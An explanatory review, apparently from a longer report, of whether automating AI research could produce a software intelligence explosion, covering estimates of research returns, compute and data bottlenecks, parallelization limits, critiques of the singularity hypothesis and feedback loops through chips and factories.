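How long a software loop appears to take depends on which model releases one counts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which fits a three-month loop very well. OpenAI took about 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, but released several models in between, including GPT-5.6. Some of these releases may be new training runs and others further training of an existing model, and one can't tell which from the version numbers.

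The interval between models also depends on whether one uses preview or release dates. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives both for OpenAI's o1 and o3. OpenAI previewed them 99 days apart, in September and December 2024, but released them 132 days apart, in December 2024 and April 2025. Commercial timing may also affect the dates. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week that Astra came out, and four development cycles are unlikely to have ended together by chance.

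Companies also work on several models at once. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview took three months to train, most of its training came before that release, so the gap between the two is a poor guide to how long either took to make. It would be better to measure the loop from when researchers start using a model to when they start using the successor it helped build. Release dates don't show this, especially for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally but did not put on general sale when it published the system card.

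## Is the software loop strong enough to accelerate by itself?

With AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the software loop would accelerate only if the returns to research effort, r, were above 1. Most published central estimates are somewhat above 1, but most of their uncertainty ranges extend below 1.

### How researchers estimate r

No laboratory has handed all its research to AI, so the estimates come from the record of human researchers. The usual method divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose efficiency doubled every 8 months while the number of researchers doubled every 12. Over two years efficiency would double three times and the workforce twice, so r would be 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5. (When a workforce grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort doubles as often as the workforce does.)

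Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects rates of efficiency growth from several areas of AI. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition, every 4 to 6 months in translation, and every 25 days in the video game Dota, though the last two figures come from rougher analyses of shorter periods.

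Eth and Davidson had two estimates for language models, 8 months and 3.6 months. They thought the 8-month estimate was too slow because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run. The 3.6-month estimate measures the cost of running a model, so it also includes cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They settled on about 6 months. They then compared such rates with the growth in the number of human researchers in each field and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster. Their range for r is 1 to 4.

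Ho and Whitfill (2025) used two methods in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The first took the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It gave central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9.

Their second method uses OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. The company's staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year, and its spending on compute by about 3.7. Ho and Whitfill give compute two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and estimate that efficiency roughly triples each year. Using the natural logarithms of these growth factors, r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96. But OpenAI also learns from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including academia would lower the growth in inputs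 and raise r.

The lowest central estimate in the table below is for computer chess. It comes from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), as cited in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
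| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language-model papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer-vision papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement-learning papers | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the price of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

(Some ranges are 90 percent intervals and others 95 percent, so their widths are only roughly comparable.)

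Chess has the best data on progress because researchers can follow programs' ratings over time, whereas the other fields offer little more than an average growth rate. Chess also gives the lowest value, which is a little worrying given that it is the best-measured field, although chess programs are very different from the systems that would do AI research.

Among the estimates with a central value, only the one for language models has a range entirely above 1. Its weakness is that it relies on a count of language papers, which may miss relevant work in other fields. For example, language models often use residual connections, a design feature inspired by work in computer vision. The true r is higher than estimated if the omitted fields grew more slowly than the counted ones, and lower if they grew faster.

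### How fast would the acceleration be?

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's levels after full automation, and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates of the exponents in Jones's law gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The pace reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is one estimate of today's rate, nine doublings take about 17 months.

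The value of λ is hard to believe. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them would duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such exponents unrealistic, but hope that the data determine the ratio of λ to β better than they determine either number. But the speed of the acceleration also depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1, and about three years if it were 0.6.

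The first doubling could also take longer than 4.5 months. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate from GPT-2 is nine months, which would double all of these times. But Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and leave out any one-time jump from automation. If automation immediately made progress 8 times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, the loop could reach ten times today's pace about two weeks later.

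Davidson and Houlden simulate the jump and the acceleration together, using many combinations of three uncertain quantities: the size of the jump, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Overall, they guess there is about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, including progress from more compute.

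The three-year result depends heavily on the jump. If software accounts for about half of recent progress, an 8-fold jump with no acceleration would already fit about four years of progress into one. Fitting ten years into one would require a much larger jump, or an r high enough for progress to speed up substantially afterwards.

The limits of software are the most speculative part of the simulation. One of the two authors explained in an online discussion that the numbers came from interviews, in which people guessed how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain. The author accepted that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions. (A wider range would also make an early end to the acceleration more likely.)

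### Two conditions instead of one

Under Jones's law, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this means enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible and divides research into many tasks instead.

AI can improve in two ways. It can become more capable, meaning that it can do a larger share of research tasks, or more efficient, meaning that it gets more research done per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. In Tadepalli's model, the number of human researchers and the stock of compute stay fixed, and extra work on one task only partly makes up for a lack of work on another.

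If efficiency improves but AI can't take on more of the tasks, the tasks that still need people limit research output. On Tadepalli's central assumptions, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited compute would raise output to at most about 6 times what the people could produce alone. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the company has to spread the same compute over all of them. The AI workforce stays the same size while research gets harder, so progress slows down. A software intelligence explosion therefore has to meet two conditions:

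- **Efficiency:** the growth rate of efficiency, divided by the growth rate of research effort, is above 1.
- **Capability:** the rate at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks, divided by the growth rate of research effort times (1 − substitutability), is above 1.

Substitutability is 0 if extra work on one task cannot make up for missing work on another, and it approaches 1 as the tasks become easier to substitute for each other. The efficiency condition is essentially the r of the earlier estimates, applied to running models rather than training them. In the long run, the smaller of the two numbers determines whether progress accelerates.

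Tadepalli bases his estimate of capability on METR's time horizon, which doubled about every 131 days from 2023 onwards. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to compute. He then uses the time skilled people took on 96 METR tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. His central estimate is that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

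His central estimate is 3.45 for the capability condition (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The efficiency estimate means that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The loop needs a factor of 2 to sustain itself.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. He warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on input ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

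The capability result of 3.45 is uncertain. His estimate of how common long tasks are comes from only 15 METR tasks, the ones that took people more than four hours. If he had fitted the curve to all tasks above one hour, each doubling of the time horizon would automate only about 30 percent of the remaining work, and the result would fall to about 1.4.

No one has estimated the substitutability between AI and human research labour either, so Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation. Using 0 instead would by itself lower the capability result to about 1.35. Making both pessimistic choices would lower it to about 0.5, and the condition would fail. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

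The efficiency result is so close to 1 that a single choice of method can determine whether it falls above or below. Tadepalli measures research effort by the growth in staff at AI laboratories. If he had also counted the compute that laboratories use for experiments, efficiency returns would be about 0.8.

Even if efficiency returns (r) were 1.07, the acceleration would be very gradual. In the simpler model, with a λ of 1 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, progress would take about seven and a half years to become ten times as fast. By then, software would have improved by about 15 factors of ten. Forethought guesses that only 12 are possible, so the loop would probably reach its limits first.

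### How fast are algorithms improving?

Much of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result comes from the rate of efficiency progress. He calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

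Published rates differ by far more than enough to change the answer. The table converts several of them into r, first with research effort measured by laboratory staff alone, which grew about 2.4-fold a year, and then with experiment compute included.

| Efficiency gain per year | What the rate describes | r, staff only | r, staff and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Training gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
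| 2.7 times | Training compute for language models, 2012–2023 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3.2 times | Price of running open models, without hardware gains | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 times | Eth and Davidson's compromise for language models | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 6.3 times | The 4.5-month doubling used by Chan and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | Cost of running language models, with cheaper chips and lower margins | 2.7 | 2.0 |

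The threshold for self-acceleration is about 2.4 times a year if research effort means staff, and about 3.2 times if it includes compute. The two most widely used kinds of estimate, 2.7 and 3.2 times a year, fall between or near these thresholds, so the answer depends as much on how research effort is defined as on the estimated rate.

The lowest rate, which Tadepalli includes in his average, comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. Together, the innovations they studied made training almost 7,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. But changes whose benefit depends on the amount of training compute account for a factor of 2,700 of that, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else.

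The software loop, by definition, runs on fixed hardware, so estimates of r from historical data are too high for it if past progress depended on growing compute. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute.

Still, a rate of 1.1 times a year is probably too low for a company that starts the loop with today's computers. Those computers are already large enough to benefit from many innovations that would be useless on a small machine. The company would lose the extra benefit of making them even larger.

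At the other extreme, the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. These figures are a poor guide to software progress because they also reflect better hardware, changes in pricing, and savings that come from extra training. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute used to run a model to a tenth takes 10 to 100 times as much compute to train it. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep increasing its training compute this way.

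The figure of 3 times a year may also be too low, because estimates based on the main training run leave out the gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Ho and Whitfill suggest that algorithmic progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

A rate of 3 to 6 times a year therefore seems easier to defend than either extreme. That would put r between about 1.3 and 2.1 if research effort is measured by staff alone, and between about 1 and 1.6 if it includes compute. But the faster rates tend to be recent, and AI tools may have done some of the research that produced them. If so, staff counts would understate research effort, and the estimate of r would be too high.

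### From human researchers to AI researchers

All of these estimates extrapolate from research by people to research by AI. Jones developed his equation for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems, one leading company could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. There are no historical data on what happens to research when its workforce grows that much in a short time.

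Ho and Whitfill suspect that the equation would exaggerate progress in such a case. With enough researchers, it predicts nearly unlimited progress almost immediately, but experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Experiments also need compute. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for this divides every estimate of r by three, which puts all of their own estimates below 1.

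AI could also become a better researcher than any person, which a count of researchers does not capture. One system with exceptional judgement about which experiments to run might achieve more than a large team, while even unlimited copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little. That could make the true r higher than estimated. But Ho and Whitfill point out that progress might have been much slower if measured by intelligence instead of efficiency, which would lower r. Tadepalli's model can't be used to settle the question because it leaves out any explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

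Another limitation is that most estimates of r use training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how cheaply a company can run its models. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether the returns to research are similar for training and running models.

The estimates above 1 share much of their data and method, so their number is weaker evidence than it may seem. Davidson and Houlden rely on computer vision, which is also one of Ho and Whitfill's three fields. Tadepalli takes one of his two figures for staff growth from Ho and Whitfill, and bases part of his efficiency rate on an estimate for computer vision. If human research is a poor guide to AI research, all of these estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

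## What could stall the software loop?

Even if the returns to research effort (r) are above 1, the software loop could stall if something other than researchers is in short supply. AI researchers mostly point to compute. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 16 participants raised possible constraints on autonomous AI research, with compute coming up in 11 interviews and data in 5.

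A bottleneck's effect on a forecast depends on whether it prevents, delays or caps acceleration. A bottleneck that prevents acceleration makes a software intelligence explosion less likely at every date, while one that delays it moves the probability to later years. A cap lets acceleration start on time and can still leave room for a lot of progress, but it makes the most extreme outcomes less likely.

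### Compute for experiments

AI research needs ideas and chips to test them on. If a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers but no new chips, how much faster it progresses depends on how well researchers can substitute for chips. If the two are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, it makes no extra progress, because it has no spare chips to test the new ideas on. If they are perfect substitutes and count equally, research goes 5.5 times as fast, the average of 10 and 1.

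Economists often describe the cases in between with this formula:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all relative to today. ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. It is 1 when the two are perfect substitutes and falls towards minus infinity as they become perfect complements. If ρ is below zero, adding labour without adding compute can raise the pace only up to a limit. The table shows what happens when compute stays fixed.

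| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 3.9 times | 5.5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 6 times | 20 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 10 times | 316 times | None |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this for AI research, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. A value above 1 means the two are substitutes (ρ above zero), and a value below 1 means they are complements.

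They got 2.58 with one method and −0.10 with another. The first method counts raw compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which suggests that they were replacing staff with compute. The second method counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to pay. Spending a growing share of the budget on something that is getting more expensive suggests that the companies couldn't do without it. (A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements.)

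If the second method is right, AI labour alone could cause an explosion only if research were already so productive that a fixed human staff could cause one too. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible. But they have only 27 observations, and they rely on a single report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company's research compute was one third of its training compute in every year. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second result in particular. So the data don't settle the main question of whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

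Tom Davidson thinks AI researchers could mostly work around a shortage of compute. His paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) replies partly to Epoch AI, which had used an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a value of −0.4 for ρ, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. At that value, trillions of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about 6 times as fast as today. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 times implausible and doubts ceilings below 30. He argues that so many researchers could design better experiments, shrink them and stop the hopeless ones early, while workers in a washing machine factory have no equivalent options. He therefore expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0.

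Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so if efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and their number stays fixed. Davidson points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against perfect complements but weaker evidence against milder ones, because the number of researchers grew a lot over the same period.

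His other good argument is that factory data show the effect of more workers but not of smarter ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be 6 times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one.

Compute for experiments therefore most likely caps how much the loop can speed up. With a ρ of −0.2, the loop could speed up a good deal before the cap mattered much, and progress would later slow as research got harder. With a ρ of −0.4 or lower, it would speed up only a little. Davidson tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite this cap, software alone multiplies effective training compute by at least 100,000 in under a year.

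### Compute for training

A better algorithm may also need a larger training run before it helps much. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with the transformer and with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target at predicting text, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. They estimate that at 2023 compute budgets, the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

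The revised estimate of all progress between 2012 and 2023 is 3,360-fold, about half the total given earlier. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more in larger training runs. At very small scale, the total gain could have been only about 20-fold, less than chips improved in ten years.

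This makes the historical record harder to interpret. Imagine a company that makes one improvement to the transformer, worth a factor of 2, and then trains larger and larger models without discovering anything else. Its algorithms would seem to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but would not improve after the first step when compared with ordinary transformers. Some of the apparent research progress in estimates of r may therefore come from larger computers.

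Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and after that no discovery helps until the company trains with more compute. Ten times the compute would then allow up to a hundred times the capability. In such a world, the software loop would run quickly for a while and then be limited by the supply of chips, with the cap rising as new hardware arrives.

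They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit ever larger computers because their computers kept getting larger. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms, though nobody knows how many there are. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. The study also leaves out later advances such as reasoning models.

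However, the finding weakens Davidson's hope for small experiments. If an algorithm excels only at large scale, researchers who test it at small scale will probably discard it.

### Work that people or AIs cannot do in parallel

The models in earlier sections assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

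Only so many researchers can do useful work at once. This limit rises as people develop better ways to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results, which Trammell calls "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on the same project.

If this technology improves at least as quickly as the AI workforce grows, the earlier results still hold. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, the acceleration still happens but takes longer. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. Knowing that r is above 1 isn't enough for us to tell which of these effects the bottleneck would have.

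There is hardly any evidence on how well large numbers of AIs would work together on research. They should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and records. Trammell thinks the switch from people to AI could cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model also share its biases, and Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

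He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Fixing the time helps separate duplicated effort from the growing difficulty of the research.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) argues that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In Tadepalli's model, described earlier, AI that can do only half the tasks raises research output at most about sixfold.

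That ceiling doesn't have to stop the loop. AI never takes over every task in the model, but research can still accelerate if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough. On Tadepalli's central estimates, each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold, and the loop needs it only to double. In 80 percent of his simulations, efficiency was a tighter constraint than the tasks left to people.

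Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, are less optimistic about what extra AI labour can do. They compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot takes every apple up to a certain height, including some that people missed, but it can't reach the rest, so a second robot of the same height finds very little. They write in the forum version, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, that one agent can be as good as one human even though two agents are not as good as two humans.

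It is unclear how far AI agents could advance an algorithm in March 2026 before they stopped making progress. The forum version puts the limit at the equivalent of around a month of professional effort, but *Does AI speed up research?* quotes the same estimate as about one week. Newer models may get further.

If Cunningham and Shetty are right, each generation of models brings a one-time jump in progress instead of a steady acceleration. The bottleneck therefore caps the progress a single generation can bring. Over several generations, it could only delay the loop, or it could stop the loop if each model's new discoveries don't help enough in building a more capable successor. Tadepalli objects that Cunningham and Shetty treat AI labour as abundant and so leave out the efficiency gains that he considers the tighter constraint.

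A similar stall can occur if AI is good at improving only one part of training. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that step 10 times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient. Making it 1,000 times as efficient still makes the whole process slightly less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

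### Data and slow feedback

One interviewed researcher said that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of that progress comes from filtering web text, which probably gives a one-time gain. Some comes from examples and practice tasks for later stages of training, which AI could help produce more of.

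It is hard to judge how far data could hold back the loop, partly because AI companies publish little about their spending on data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claim that one newer dataset gave a tenfold efficiency gain, although most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the opposing view that most new algorithms help models get more out of the data they already have, in which case data would not become a bottleneck.

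Practice tasks are easiest to make when a computer can check the answer. For many other skills, feedback has to come from the real world. If it takes six months to find out whether a business plan worked, an AI cannot learn the result sooner by thinking faster. In Burtsev's model of delays, a loop with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month delay needs at least about ten months to double a small lead.

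Slow feedback would therefore delay progress, while a lack of data with no substitute would limit how far the skills that need it could improve. Both problems may affect AI research less, because many of its experiments run entirely on computers and give a measurable result as soon as they finish. Wider use of AI would also generate more data, though only as fast as people adopt it.

### Training time

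Waiting for new models to finish training mainly slows the loop. Forethought's estimate, described earlier, that the acceleration would take only about 20 percent longer depends on companies shortening their training runs.

Trammell argues that training runs may have a minimum length, at least until the hardware improves, because some of the calculations in a run have to wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips let a company do more runs side by side, but making each run shorter takes technical advances such as faster chips.

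A minimum time to produce each new model would limit the loop's speed, but the limit could be very high. If each model improves efficiency by 10 percent and takes three months, efficiency grows 46 percent a year. If each model takes two weeks, efficiency grows about 12-fold a year. A minimum time therefore rules out a singularity but not a very fast and dangerous period of progress.

### Acceleration in easily checked skills only

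The software loop could also work as expected and still have a limited effect on the rest of the world. The loop needs only the narrow capabilities described earlier, and the broad ones could lag behind if they depend on scarce data or on judgement that nobody knows how to test.

Some of this unevenness appears within AI research. In the system cards that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often failed at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with rapid progress in software, games and mathematics and slower progress in messier fields.

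They also give a condition for when the acceleration would spread to broad capabilities. In an earlier example, a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raised the rate of improvement by 1.33 percent, which is above the threshold of 1, so efficiency accelerates. Suppose that each 1 percent rise in efficiency also makes broad capabilities 0.5 percent less responsive to further gains. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.33 − 0.5, or 0.83, which is below the threshold, so they keep improving but at a slowing rate, even as the algorithms improve faster and faster.

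This bottleneck would therefore delay or cap the effects of the loop without stopping it. It might also be temporary, because a narrow system optimizing its benchmark score could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples or keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm would help with almost everything. The bottleneck also offers less protection against some dangers than others. Hacking, for example, could be among the skills that accelerate, because it is easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked.

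### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects to the growth assumptions behind the idea. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that machines may approach the human level, but he sees no good reason to expect accelerating growth to continue until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that deserves little credence without extraordinary evidence.

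Forecasters have wrongly expected fast growth to continue before. A well-known model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more money and people into the research.

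Software progress can still accelerate while research productivity falls, because the condition that r be above 1 already accounts for the decline. Thorstad's own example of chips illustrates this. If chips doubled in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times. Productivity fell 18-fold, so keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research effort, or a little over four doublings. By this rough calculation, r for chips was about 5, well above 1, even though ideas became much harder to find. Software may well have a lower r.

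Thorstad's demand for evidence that the growth would last is harder to answer. Every estimate of r comes from human researchers, and several of the bottlenecks above would appear only later, as the AI workforce grows. But a forecast of catastrophe may not need the growth to last that long. Davidson and Houlden guess that there is about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress within one year. That is nothing like a singularity, and it would be possible even if experiments capped the pace at ten times today's. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against forecasts that require machines vastly more intelligent than people, but much weaker against those that require only a few years of very fast progress.

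## Can the loops through money, chips and factories sustain themselves?

The software loop runs on a fixed stock of chips, while the loops through money, chips and factories add to that stock. These loops can take years to complete a cycle, but they may be more likely than the software loop to sustain themselves. Doubling the number of researchers may not double what they find, because discoveries get harder to make. But as Forethought points out, twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories, provided they don't run short of materials.

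Forethought gives rough odds that each loop would accelerate by itself once AI has fully automated it: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology, 80 percent for chip production, and 90 percent for the three loops combined. The figure for chip technology rests on the historical record, which suggests an r of about 5 for chips, in line with the rough calculation from Thorstad's example. Adding AI researchers without adding laboratories and equipment would achieve less than this record suggests. All these odds are judgements, and they ignore regulation and war.

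### How fast could robots and factories double?

Machines that only copy themselves grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time. That time depends on how long the machines take to produce goods worth as much as they are, how quickly they wear out, and how much of the output their owners reinvest. Suppose robots and factories produce their own worth in three years, and a tenth wear out each year. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock grows by about 23 percent a year and doubles in about three years. If they reinvest half and sell the rest, it grows by less than 7 percent a year and takes more than ten years to double.

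*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the economic literature and concludes that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth. For growth to keep accelerating, the robots would also have to get better at making robots. Forethought considers this likely, and notes that innovation has more than made up for past scarcity of raw materials.

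Estimates of how long industrial capacity would take to double are mostly guesswork. The forum post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* assumes one year, which would multiply capacity about 1,000-fold in a decade. In its timeline, AI automates the development of its successors between 2028 and 2032, and makes robots useful for most work two or three years later. Industry then takes three to five years to convert to robot production, a figure based on the car industry and the recent construction of AI data centres. The 1,000-fold increase arrives between 2044 and 2050.

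The one-year doubling is by far the weakest step. According to a reader's comment under the post, the robot industry has grown fivefold in 20 years, to about $50 billion, which means it doubled every 8.6 years. The same reader mentions optimistic projections of $2.5 trillion by 2035, which would require a doubling roughly every year and a half. Another comment suggests that mass production could begin before robots are profitable, because investors and governments would pay in advance, as they did for AI data centres. Advance funding would start the timeline earlier but would not make the machines copy themselves any faster.

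The post's author still gives a 50 percent chance of a takeoff by 2032, before any of this happens. He or she means the industrial route as an upper bound on how long a takeoff could take if nobody finds a better way for AI to learn. With 1,000 times the compute, training runs that take months today would take hours, and research that might otherwise take centuries could take months.

Forethought describes a similar "gradual scenario", in which neither software nor chip technology can sustain an acceleration unless chip production grows too. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, because factories take so long to build, but eventually doubles every few months or faster. Chip production would have plenty of room to grow, since Forethought allows for a 100,000-fold increase on Earth, or about 17 doublings.

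### When the loops help each other

The loops can sustain each other even if none could sustain itself alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors that speed each other up. For example, better software speeds up chip research, and better chips speed up software research. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

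Cunningham and colleagues express this condition using a matrix, or grid, of elasticities. Each entry is the percentage by which one input's rate of improvement rises when another input (or the same one) rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the links, is above 1.

One can check the condition by hand with two sectors. Suppose 1 percent better software raises the rate of software improvement by 0.7 percent and the rate of chip improvement by 0.4 percent. Suppose also 1 percent better chips raise the rate of chip improvement by 0.7 percent and the rate of software improvement by 0.3 percent. Each sector by itself falls 0.3 short of the threshold of 1. Together they accelerate, because the product of the two cross-effects (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12) is larger than the product of the two shortfalls (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).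 If the cross-effects were 0.3 and 0.2, their product would be 0.06 and progress would slow.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years.

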